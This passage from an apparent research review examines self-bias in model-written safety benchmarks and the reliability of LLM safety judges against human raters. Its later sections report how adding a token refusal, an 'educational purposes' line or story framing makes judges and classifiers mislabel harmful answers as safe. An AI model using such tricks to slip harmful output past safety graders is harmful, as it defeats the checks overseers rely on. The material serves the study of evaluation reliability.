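### Repetitive text and the diversity remedy

The instructions for each text specified a topic, style and length, but the models still repeated themselves. In Bemba and Aymara, a model's texts on different topics shared more character sequences with each other than with other models' texts. Xu and colleagues suggest that models reuse a few patterns in languages where they are weak, and that each model then handles its own patterns better than other models do.

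About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's repeated the same phrases over and over. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeated a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it into a sensible English paragraph. When the models translated Gemini's faulty Bemba texts, the repetition remained in 81% of Gemini's translations, 87% of GPT-4.1's and 95% of Claude's. These faults can't be the whole explanation for self-bias, since none of Claude's texts had them and Claude had the largest self-bias when it did both jobs.

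A model that writes a benchmark can also avoid material it translates badly. In the main experiment, the models wrote a reference translation along with each text. When the team asked for the text alone, the models wrote texts that were harder to translate, which suggests that they had been avoiding difficult material. Self-bias remained in this version, so the avoidance wasn't its only source either.

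Xu and colleagues tried to reduce self-bias by selecting the most varied texts. From each set of 200, they took the 50 that least resembled the model's other texts and compared them with the 50 most repetitive ones and a random 50. With the independent metric as grader, Gemini's self-bias was −0.240 on the repetitive texts, −0.207 on the random ones and −0.170 on the varied ones. Claude's was −0.205, −0.053 and 0.045 respectively. The random texts are the fair baseline, because a team wouldn't otherwise choose the most repetitive ones, and the gain over them is modest. The method also requires four times as many texts as the final test uses. When the models also did the grading, choosing varied texts made no significant difference for GPT-4.1.

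The language may matter more than the selection. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended chatbot questions, and two of the three models showed much less self-bias in English than in Bemba. Gemini's went from −0.385 in Bemba to −0.018 in English, and Claude's from −0.180 to 0.005. GPT-4.1's barely changed (−0.218 and −0.205). Most of the safety benchmarks discussed so far are in English, so the large translation figures are a poor guide to the self-bias in those benchmarks.

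### Mistakes in the answer key

In mathematics and multiple-choice tests, the writer also supplies the correct answers, and it may get some wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, found that this was the main source of self-bias in such tests. They had seven models write questions on mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with established human-made benchmarks. They divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, so that a hard test wouldn't look like a biased one:

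self-bias = relative accuracy on the model's own test − relative accuracy on the human-made test

Here a positive number means the test favours the model that wrote it. The average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with 1.1 times the average accuracy on the human-made mathematics test would typically reach about 1.2 times the average on the test it wrote.

To find the causes, the team changed one part of the test at a time. They used a model's answers as the key to human-written questions, had the model reword human-written questions, and tested the model on its own questions after removing its style and correcting the key. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of subject matter had the next largest effect, followed by writing style. These shares are approximate, because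 the three effects add up to more than the total self-bias. They also depend on OpenAI's o3-mini, which the team used instead of human annotators to reword and relabel the models' questions.

A wrong answer key favours the model that wrote it because models repeat their mistakes. If a model calculates 7 × 8 as 54, it will put 54 in the key and give the same answer in the test. It then gets a point for its mistake, while a model that answers 56 is marked wrong. The same can happen in a safety test. A model that wrongly labels the wedding question "harmful" will probably also refuse to answer it, and the refusal will be scored as correct.

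Yuan and colleagues then tried to remove the bias in stages. The writing models pooled their lists of topics, reworded one another's questions, and revised their answer keys after seeing how the others had answered. In mathematics, these steps together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining questions from several models into one test reduced it to 0.022, and giving more weight to the models whose tests agreed best with the combined result reduced it to 0.014.

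Most of the improvement thus came from dilution. If seven models contribute equally, only a seventh of the questions each one answers are its own. Self-bias was 0.030 with three writers and 0.005 with seven under the weighted method. The combined tests also agreed better with the human-made ones, with an average correlation of 0.833 instead of 0.655, but required about 30% more computation. A mixture can't correct a mistake that most of the writers share, and the weighting would favour writers who share it.

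Some skills tests show no consistent advantage for the model that wrote them. *BenchBench* (2026) found that most model families did slightly better on computer-science questions written by their own family, but Claude and Qwen3 did worse. It cautions that a family may write harder questions, which would look like bias against itself. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), a study of reasoning about faulty text, none of four families scored highest on its own benchmark. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh competing social roles, rebuilt its benchmark with a second model as the writer. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on both its own version and GPT-4.1's.

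### When the judge is related to the model it grades

Developers often train one model on another's answers, and a judge may also favour a model that was trained on the judge's answers or those of a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues named this problem in *Preference Leakage* (2025) and tested for it by training small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The same three models then judged the small models against each other.

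The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both students' teachers. The score is the difference between the two, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and its score is 20%. The published score is the average of the scores for the two students in a pair.

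With Mistral 7B as the student model, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Every pair with a large score included Gemini, so the effect depends heavily on which models a team combines. The effect was also weaker when the judges were less closely related to the teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when models closely related to the teachers judged the students, and to 2.8% when the judges came from older series by the same companies.

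The judges did no better than guessing at identifying their students' answers. But a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their teachers. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing their format cut it to 9.8%. Calibrating the judge's scores on separate examples worked best of the five remedies that Li and colleagues tried on human-labelled comparisons.

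A judge from another company therefore isn't necessarily independent in a safety test. If a small open model learned to refuse from answers written by a GPT model, a GPT judge might approve of its refusals partly because of their style. However, the experiments compared how helpful or well written answers were, and bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer. Judging an answer "safe" or "unsafe" is probably more like answering such a question when the grading rules are precise.

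### Judges' preference for their own text

A judge can also favour its own answers without any training link. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even when the judges didn't know who had written it. Both rankings are of the same answer, so the quality of the answer can't explain the difference.

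Familiarity is a likely cause of self-preference. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured perplexity, or how hard a text is for a model to predict. For a small version of Llama 3.1, the median was 1.32 for its own text, 2.60 for text by other models and 7.04 for human text. They cite earlier work in which self-preference was stronger when the text was easier for the judge to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judge panels, therefore records how predictable each answer is to the judge and tests how far this explains a preference for the judge's own model family. Familiarity doesn't always raise a model's scores for its own answers, though. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama models marked down their own answers for faithfulness to the source, although human raters saw little difference between models.

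In safety tests, a lenient judge can look biased towards its own answers. For *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns psychological safety, Gemini gave its own answers an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. But Gemini was lenient in general. On crisis handling, it flagged 9.7% of answers as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, separates the two effects by estimating each judge's general leniency and each model's general quality, then checking whether the judge still overrates its own family. None of its three judges did so to any important degree. Llama 4 Maverick was the most lenient judge, but it scored its own answers lower than those of the other 24 models.

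*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did find a preference after similar adjustments. Models wrote the benchmark's 500 prompts, which cover risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded the responses, including their own. Across 7,489 verdicts, the odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when it came from a model in the judge's own family. For example, a 30% chance of that verdict would fall to about 23%.

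The preference didn't change the general order of the models, whose failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%. It could matter more for models with similar scores. Gemini, Grok and Kimi each failed between 31.9% and 33.6% of the prompts, and only Gemini had a relative among the judges. But that relative counted for just 5% of the combined grade, and the three models stayed in the same order after Krishna-Kumar and colleagues adjusted for family preference.

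*MHSafeEval* (2026) used a weaker check. Its two judges, from OpenAI and Google, agreed on the harmfulness of replies about as often for an older GPT model (60%) as for a Gemini model (62%). The study takes this as a sign that neither judge favoured its own model family. But if both judges favoured their own families to the same extent, their agreement could be equally low on both sets of replies.

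### What could happen with harmful queries

The evidence on judges applies fairly directly to safety tests, because the judges in several of these studies graded safety. The effect of writing the questions is harder to predict. Familiar text helps a translation model because the model interprets it more accurately, but a safe model has to refuse harmful queries, and familiarity could affect refusal in more than one way.

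A model might score higher on a benchmark it wrote because it recognises danger more easily in its own phrasing. Its blind spots could also raise its score, because if it doesn't recognise some kind of request as harmful, it may neither write such requests for the test nor refuse them in use. But its reluctance to write harmful text could lower its score. Suppose a model is asked for 100 harmful requests and declines to write the 20 most alarming. It would have refused all 20 as a test taker, and it refuses 70% of the other 80. Its refusal rate would be 76% on the full set but is only 70% on the set it wrote.

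*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether models score differently on safety questions written by their own family. The benchmark consists of Japanese conversations, written by several models, in which a user works towards an unethical medical request. For Claude, Gemini and Qwen, the team sampled 300 questions by the same family and 300 by others. Two models from outside these three families scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 10 (safe). The team adjusted every score for the model's average and the question's average, so that neither a safe model nor an easy question would distort the comparison.

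None of the three families had an advantage on its own questions. Gemini's adjusted score was 0.05 points lower on them and Qwen's was 0.09 lower, but neither difference was significant. Claude's was 1.11 points lower, which was highly significant.

The result for Claude doesn't necessarily mean that it was less safe on its own questions. Claude models averaged 8.81 out of 10 on the whole benchmark, which left them little room to score higher on easy questions. Suppose they scored 9 on everything, while the average for all models was 7 on Claude's questions and 5.9 on the rest. Claude would be 2 points above average on its own questions and 3.1 above on the rest, so the adjusted comparison would show a disadvantage of 1.1 points even though its replies were equally safe on both. Gemini models averaged 5.66 and Qwen models 6.27, so this problem affects them less, and their results are better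 evidence that authorship made little difference.

The way Liu and colleagues selected questions could also have hidden an advantage. They kept a harmful question only if at least two of five models refused it, and the five came from the same families as the models they later tested. They also discarded conversations that a model refused to write. Their result therefore applies to the questions that passed both filters, and is weaker evidence of what each family would have written or left out.

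*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) provides similar evidence from questions that models wrote to bring out social prejudice. Models gave biased answers about as often when the questions came from their own model family as when they came from another. These aren't requests that a model should refuse, however, so the study doesn't test whether a model recognises dangerous requests written in its own wording.

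None of these studies repeats the full experiment by Xu and colleagues with harmful queries, which would require the same models to write the requests, answer them and grade the answers. The direct evidence on question writing shows no sign that models look safer on their own questions, but it covers few model families and a narrow set of subjects.

Models can also show self-bias when they check test items before use. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that the supplied text can't answer, had models both write and check the items. Some were more likely to approve their own items than other models were, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own. The team therefore kept only items that every checking model approved. Requiring unanimous approval stops one model from passing its own poor items, but it also discards any good item that a single checker misjudges,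 and those may be the hardest ones.

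## How far model labels agree with human raters

When several models check one another's labels, they can all miss the same mistake. Having people label some of the same items can reveal it. Four safety benchmarks from 2026 include a comparison of model and human labels, each for a different kind of harm.

For IndicSafe, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used GPT-4o to label models' answers as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models write prompts and answers in 13 language versions, based on rules that GPT-5 had extracted from AI laws and policy documents. Five models then decided whether each item broke its rule. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example by flattering users or claiming to have feelings. In *MHSafeEval*, GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in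 simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 5, and a rating of 2 or more counted as harmful.

| Study | Sample and task | Raters | Agreement between model and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, IndicSafe | 3,000 answers, four labels | 18 bilingual employees | Kappa 0.64 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Zhao and colleagues, BabelSafe | 1,040 prompts and answers, yes or no | Ten online workers per item | 81.6% | Not reported |
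| Huang and colleagues, main check | 90 answers, yes or no | Six people, two per answer | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, check by rule | 180 answers, yes or no | Six people, two per answer | 82.2%, kappa 0.65 | 86.7%, kappa 0.73 |
| *MHSafeEval* | 100 counselling sessions, yes or no | Two counselling experts | 80–87%, kappa 0.33–0.39 | Not reported |

Some raters were more independent than others. The BabelSafe team recruited theirs through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Huang and colleagues used members of their own research group, who may share the authors' view of the rules. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri told their raters to use Google Translate if they needed it, so some of the human labels may depend on machine translation.

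In the first three benchmarks, the human raters also worked from much the same definitions as the models. Their agreement therefore shows that they applied the definitions in the same way, but it doesn't show that the definitions capture what is harmful.

### Why 87% agreement can mean a kappa of 0.33

The agreement percentages for the counselling sessions are similar to those for EUDAIMONIA, but the kappas are about half as high. This happens when one of the two labels is rare.

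Suppose a person and a model each call 10 of 100 answers unsafe, and they agree on 90. They must both have said "unsafe" on five answers and "safe" on 85, and split on the other ten. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 82% of the answers (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9):

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

When the person and the model each labelled 50 answers unsafe, the same 90% agreement gave a kappa of 0.8. The lower kappa is a useful warning, because the model found only five of the ten answers that the person considered unsafe. A judge that called every answer safe would also agree with the person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

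In the counselling sessions, "harmless" was the rare label. The published percentages for one of the two experts work back to these counts:

| | Expert: harmful | Expert: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 75 | 5 |
| Judge: harmless | 7 | 4 |

The judge agreed with one expert on 79 of 91 sessions, or 87%. But it labelled 11 sessions harmless, and this expert considered seven of those harmful, so most of the judge's harmless labels were wrong by this expert's standard. The other expert considered 23 of 90 sessions harmless, and the judge labelled 14 of those harmful.

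The experts also disagreed with each other. *MHSafeEval* doesn't report how often, but its other figures imply that they agreed on at most 70 of the 86 sessions on which both gave a verdict. Their kappa was at most about 0.41, so the judge may have agreed with each expert about as well as they agreed with each other. All these figures exclude sessions that an expert marked "neutral", which were probably among the hardest to judge.

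The same judge can get very different kappa values on different datasets, because kappa depends on the share of answers that are unsafe. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe answers and clears 90% of safe ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the answers are unsafe. If only a tenth are unsafe, its kappa falls to 0.59, even though its accuracy is still 90%. The gap between 0.64 for IndicSafe and 0.71 for EUDAIMONIA is therefore weak evidence of which judge was better.

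A judge model can have a low overall error rate and still miss many unsafe answers. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 answers labelled by GPT-4o and found that it had labelled 33 unsafe answers safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, an error rate of 12%. GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of all the answers in the study unsafe. If the rate was the same in this sample, it flagged about 75 answers, about 60 of them correctly, and missed 33 of about 93 unsafe answers, or more than a third.

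The BabelSafe percentages are hard to interpret for a different reason. A quarter of the sample was unsafe prompts that the team had altered to get past safety filters, so a rater who answered "yes, this breaks the rule" every time would have agreed with all of those labels.

### Where agreement falls

In the BabelSafe check, human raters agreed with 88.1% of the labels on simple prompts, 82.8% on more elaborate prompts and 72.6% on answers. Answers are usually longer than prompts and can be helpful in one paragraph and harmful in the next, so raters have more to disagree about. Zhao and colleagues also made the answers difficult on purpose. The unsafe ones avoid openly malicious language, and the safe ones engage with the request before steering away from it. The 15.5-point gap between simple prompts and answers is therefore partly a result of the benchmark's design.

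The agreement figures would probably have been lower if Zhao and colleagues had not filtered the items first. They kept an item only if at least four of the five models gave it the same label, so the human raters never saw the items the models disagreed on more, which people are likely to disagree on too.

The number of possible labels also affects agreement. IndicSafe's four classes allow more kinds of disagreement than a yes-or-no question, and two of them overlap. The instructions define a safe answer as harmless or containing an appropriate refusal, but "refusal" is also a separate label. If a person labels a polite refusal "safe" and GPT-4o labels it "refusal", the disagreement lowers kappa even though neither considers the answer harmful.

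Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also calculated a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe". Weighting raised the overall kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67, but it raised the kappa for misinformation from 0.59 to 0.71, so much of the disagreement there was about borderline cases.

Two raters can agree that something is harmful but disagree on how harmful it is. The counselling experts gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the comparison doesn't test the judge's distinction between a 2 and a 4. A benchmark that reports average severity would need a separate check of the grades.

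Agreement varied by subject. In IndicSafe, kappa was 0.71 for instructions for illegal or violent acts and 0.70 for health misinformation, but 0.61 for both political manipulation and discrimination by gender or caste. It was lowest, at 0.56, for prompts the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous. Local knowledge may explain part of this pattern, since a rater has to know what a remark about a caste implies, but it can't explain all of it, because religious hatred also depends on local knowledge and had a kappa of 0.67.

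Agreement varied by language in IndicSafe, with kappa ranging from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. With about 250 answers per language, some of that range could be chance. In the BabelSafe check, agreement on answers ranged only from 69.5% in Italian to 75% in Chinese, a much smaller difference than the one between prompts and answers. Most of the languages in the BabelSafe check have far more text available for training models than Nepali does.

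Even experts can find it hard to recognise harms in their own field. In one example from *MHSafeEval*, a client says that herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants and that they would rather take the supplements. The counsellor replies that some people do prefer natural approaches. The reply sounds harmless, but a client might take it as permission to stop a prescribed drug. The experts agreed least about cases like this, in which the counsellor goes along with a harmful idea without proposing it.

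A judge's results also depend on who wrote its instructions. Huang and colleagues revised their instructions until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading of each rule, and then compared Claude with people from their own group. On the 180 answers in the check by rule, Claude's kappa with people was 0.65. With the same instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.59 and GPT-5.4's was 0.44. A human check of one judge therefore doesn't show how well another judge with the same instructions would agree with people.

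### When people disagree about harm

All these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, but people often disagree about what is harmful. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studied that disagreement by asking 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm).

The team asked DeepSeek-V3 to write 11 versions of each of the 5,692 prompts in AIR-Bench 2024, ranging from fully harmless to clearly harmful. A search algorithm then picked 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, covering many subjects and emphasising borderline cases. The requested harm level had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the prompts in exactly the same order. The model could therefore roughly control how harmful its prompts were, but its scale did not closely match people's.

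People disagreed most about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the requested scale. Because the team favoured borderline prompts, the study shows more disagreement than a typical refusal benchmark would. People would probably disagree much less about AdvBench's openly criminal requests, for example.

Some of the disagreement was weakly related to raters' traits. People who used social media more or had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while the content of the prompts explained 27%.

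Li and colleagues also tested how much information about individual raters is lost when ratings are averaged. They gave GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts and asked it to predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average. When it saw the group's average ratings instead, its predictions for individuals were off by 25.4 points. Averaging therefore loses some information, though even the predictions based on a person's own ratings were far from exact.

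Yes-or-no labels did much worse. WildGuard, a model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, was off by 40.3 points when its labels counted as 0 or 100, compared with 38.6 for random guesses. WildGuard may still separate clear cases well, but yes-or-no labels poorly describe opinions that fall in between.

Earlier researchers had also asked whose judgement a safety label represents. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues' 2023 dataset, DICES, contains safety ratings of conversational AI from people with varied backgrounds. According to Li and colleagues, DICES, unlike PluriHarms, did not deliberately target cases on which people were likely to disagree.

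Disagreement among human raters limits how closely any judge can match them. If 70 of 100 people call a prompt harmful and the rest call it harmless, a judge can agree with at most 70% of them. This limit may partly explain the low figure for BabelSafe's answers.

### Do models agree with each other more than people do?

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement between models with agreement between people on social media posts about the 2024 US election. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Meta labelled nearly 100,000 posts, and 34 crowdworkers labelled a random 1,000, with three people per post. Both models and people answered yes or no to five labels for each post. The labels call for judgements about harm similar to those needed for chatbot test prompts, though the posts themselves are not test prompts. The table gives the average kappa between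 pairs of models and between pairs of people.

| Label | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Sensationalism | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Satire | 0.53 | 0.16 |

On every label, the models agreed with each other more than people did. People agreed on 92% of the posts when labelling satire, but their kappa was only 0.16 because satire was rare and they mostly agreed that a post wasn't satire.

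Workers who were politically further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation. But the evidence is thin, because only three of the 34 workers were Republicans and only one described themselves as very conservative. The statistical tests used about 3,000 sets of labels, but each worker labelled about 88 posts, so the habits of one or two people could look like a difference between political groups.

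The models' agreement may be higher because they label more consistently. A model applies the same definition to the last post as to the first, and Wang and colleagues used settings that kept random variation low. People get tired, lose interest or forget part of the instructions. Some workers ticked every box or none until the team tightened its entry requirements. That stopped the behaviour but may not have removed milder carelessness.

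The BabelSafe results give this explanation some support. Individual raters matched 72.6% of the labels on answers, but the majority vote of the ten raters matched 82.7%. Pooling ratings cancels out some individual slips, so agreement should rise if part of the disagreement was random error.

Models may also agree because they share a viewpoint that many people don't hold. Developers train them in similar ways and on much of the same public text, so the labels from six models may be far less independent than those from six people. A panel of models could therefore label a post unanimously even when people are divided over it, and the dataset would not show that disagreement.

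Consistency alone doesn't explain all of the election results. If models were simply more careful than people, their labels should come close to the human majority, because a majority vote removes some of the carelessness. For conspiracy they came fairly close, with an average kappa of 0.62 between the majority of three models and the majority of three people. For speculation it was only 0.31, although pairs of models agreed with each other at 0.58. A majority of three people is still an unreliable standard, but the models appear to have applied a consistent idea of speculation that differed from the workers'. Using five models instead of three slightly reduced agreement with people.

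Most human raters agreed with the models' label on 215 of the 260 BabelSafe answers (82.7%). On the other 45, the raters either split evenly or mostly chose the opposite label. At least four of the five models had agreed on the label for each of those 45, so near-unanimity among models did not guarantee that most people would agree.

The clearest example is EUDAIMONIA's rule against flattery. Two people gave the same verdict on 18 of 20 answers, so the rule wasn't unusually hard for people to apply. The three model judges matched people's verdicts only 65% to 70% of the time. Yet across the whole benchmark, the models' kappas with each other on this rule were between 0.68 and 0.82, among the highest for any rule. The models seem to share a standard for excessive praise that differs from the raters' standard. But people rated only 20 answers, and the raters came from a single research group,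 so their standard could also be unusual.

On other rules, Claude agreed with human raters at least as often as they agreed with each other. For speech patterns meant to make a chatbot sound human, such as artificial hesitations, two people agreed 75% of the time, while Claude agreed with them 82.5% of the time. A model may therefore be able to replace a rater on some rules but not others, and an average over nine rules can hide a failure on one.

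Models also don't always agree with each other. The two judges in *MHSafeEval* agreed on only 41% of the replies from one of the models that played the counsellor. Both judges are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might agree more. But the result shows that model judges aren't always as consistent as they were in the election study.

Imperfect agreement on single answers may matter less if a team only wants to rank models. Huang and colleagues had Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini grade the same answers from 26 models and found nearly identical rankings, with correlations of at least 0.96. The absolute scores differed much more. Claude Opus 5.5 broke 28.5% of the rules tested according to Claude Opus 4.6, but 41.2% according to GPT-5.4. The model judges might also produce similar rankings because they all reward the same behaviour. The study had human labels for only 270 answers, far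 too few to rank 26 models by human judgement.

Researchers could separate carelessness from differences of opinion by asking the same people to label the same items again a few weeks later. Someone who was careless the first time will often change their answer, while someone with a different view of harm will usually repeat it. Adding more model judges can't show why people disagree.

Nearly everyone would give the same label to a blunt request for help with a serious crime, so whose judgment the labels reflect hardly matters there. It matters more for borderline prompts. Suppose a benchmark has 80 clearly harmful prompts and 20 that divide people evenly, and a model refuses the 80 and answers the 20. The tested model scores 80% if model judges label all 100 prompts "harmful", but 100% if they label the 20 "harmless". Without human raters, the team wouldn't know that half the public would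 object to either set of labels. Publishing the share of raters who chose each label would let readers calculate the score both ways.

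## Experiments that change an answer's wording to test the judge

A judge and a person can give the same labels for different reasons. To find out what a judge responds to, researchers alter a surface feature of an answer without changing how safe it is, then check whether the verdict changes. They call such a feature an artifact. An apology is an obvious artifact to test, because models often apologise when they refuse, and a judge could come to treat the apology itself as a sign of safety.

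*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges this way at the AI company Cohere. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, toxicity, self-harm, sexual content and child sexual abuse. Answers from five models gave 2,303 pairs. Two specialists labelled which answer was safer in each pair about child sexual abuse, which made up half the dataset, and three people labelled each of the other pairs. The judges were versions of Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are for an earlier generation of models.

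### An answer against its own copy

The team altered answers by putting an apology at the start, adding an invented source, adding a friendly offer of more help at the end, or having a model reword the answer at greater length. In the first test, a judge saw an answer next to its altered copy and had to pick the safer one or call a tie. The right verdict was always a tie because the content was the same.

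net preference = share of comparisons the altered copy wins − share the original wins

GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for the apologetic copy was 97% (the abstract gives 98%), so it chose that copy at least 97 times in 100. Nine of the 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy by at least 39%.

In this test, the two copies differ only in the apology, so even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison. The second test is closer to how teams use judges. A judge compared answers from two different models to give each model a win rate. The researchers then altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. Adding an apology changed the win rate by 10 points or more for five judges. For GPT-4 Turbo, the shift was 15 points, enough to raise a model's win rate from 50% to 65%.

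The table shows seven of the judges. In the order column, a positive number means the judge favoured the answer shown first.

| Judge | Net preference for apology | Win-rate shift, apology | Win-rate shift, order | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 | 18 | 71% |
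| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% | 4 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49% | −8 | 0 | 62% |

The order of the two answers had the largest effect on win rates, up to 29 points, but it is also the easiest to correct. A team can show the judge each pair in both orders and average the results, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did when they measured the other artifacts. Averaging can't remove the effect of an apology, because the apology is part of the answer. Order matters only when a judge compares two answers, and most refusal benchmarks grade answers one at a time.

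The other changes mattered less. Invented sources lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points and never raised it. Friendly endings and longer wording changed win rates by at most 2 points. Earlier studies had found that judges favour long answers, but the longer answers in those studies may also have been better. The instructions given to the judges here may also have reduced any preference for length, because they included a worked example in which an answer tied with a longer rewording of itself.

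Random variation can't account for the large shifts. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, but every judge's win rates stayed within a point.

### What agreement with people can hide

The judges agreed with the human labels on 62% to 71% of pairs. Agreement was 47% to 59% on self-harm, though the dataset has only 108 such pairs. The instructions probably lowered these figures, because judges had to call a tie if both answers were equally safe, while people were encouraged to choose the better-written one.

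A judge's agreement with people was also a poor guide to whether apologies would affect its choices. Apologies barely affected Command R Plus, which had the joint lowest agreement, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement and a 66% net preference for apologetic copies.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how this can happen with an imagined dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. If it had 50 safe answers, 40 of them with an apology, and 50 unsafe answers with none, a judge that only checked for an apology would label 90 of the 100 correctly, with a kappa of 0.8. That is higher than Claude's 0.71 on EUDAIMONIA, even though this judge doesn't assess safety. If a new model apologised and then gave harmful help, the judge would label every answer safe.

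A sample can expose a judge's reliance on apologies only if it includes unsafe answers that apologise and safe answers that don't. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't help. If 40 of the 50 safe answers and 40 of the 50 unsafe answers apologised, a judge that labelled answers safe only when they apologised would be right on just 50 of the 100.

### How far panels helped

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three judge panels that decided by majority vote. The first had larger models, the second had smaller models, and the third had three models chosen for their strengths and opposing biases. Each panel agreed with people on 70% or 71% of pairs, about as often as the best single judge.

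The chosen panel, made up of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, resisted artifacts best but still reacted to apologies and order. Individually, Llama favoured the first answer and Claude the second by similar amounts, so their votes could partly cancel out. But both favoured apologies, and together they could outvote Command R Plus. The team picked the members using results from the same dataset it then used to test the panel, so the panel might do less well on new data.

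### Retests on newer judges

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a model to change the style of 100 whole answers, half of them harmful, by rewriting them as lists, news reports or stories. Human labels for the rewritten answers matched those for the originals almost perfectly. HarmBench's classifier missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers (12%) in their original form and 18 (36%) when they were rewritten as stories. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful stories than harmful originals, and all four judges tested were slightly more accurate on lists. The judges were open safety classifiers from 2024 or earlier.

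Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, came closer to repeating the Cohere experiment, but had judges grade one answer at a time. They took 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from JailbreakBench's public records, added fixed text before or after each one without changing the original wording, and counted how often a correct verdict became wrong. They also had most judges grade the unaltered answers three times, to measure how often a verdict changes when the answer doesn't.

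GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 291 of the 300 harmful answers unsafe. When a short refusal was added before the answer, it changed 58 of those verdicts (19.9%) to "safe", although it was inconsistent on only 0.5% of unaltered answers. The added text also presented the answer as hypothetical, so the refusal may not explain the whole effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4% of its verdicts with the same text. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, was more vulnerable to a sentence that said the answer was for educational purposes, which changed 12.3% of its verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more than 1.2% of its verdicts for any of the added texts, which is within its normal inconsistency.

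The error rate also depended on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 39% of answers from Vicuna, an older open model, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If all these models started their harmful answers with a token refusal, the judge would overstate Vicuna's safety much more than the others'.

Two people checked 100 of the changed verdicts and confirmed 90 as mistakes by the judge. In the other ten, an answer labelled as a refusal in the dataset contained usable harmful content. One of the checkers was an author, and the other saw only part of the sample.

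Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured apologies in the Cohere tests, so Claude Haiku 4.5's result looks like progress, though some of the difference could come from grading single answers instead of pairs. Zhou and colleagues used small and mid-sized commercial models, so their results don't show how the strongest judges of 2026 would respond.

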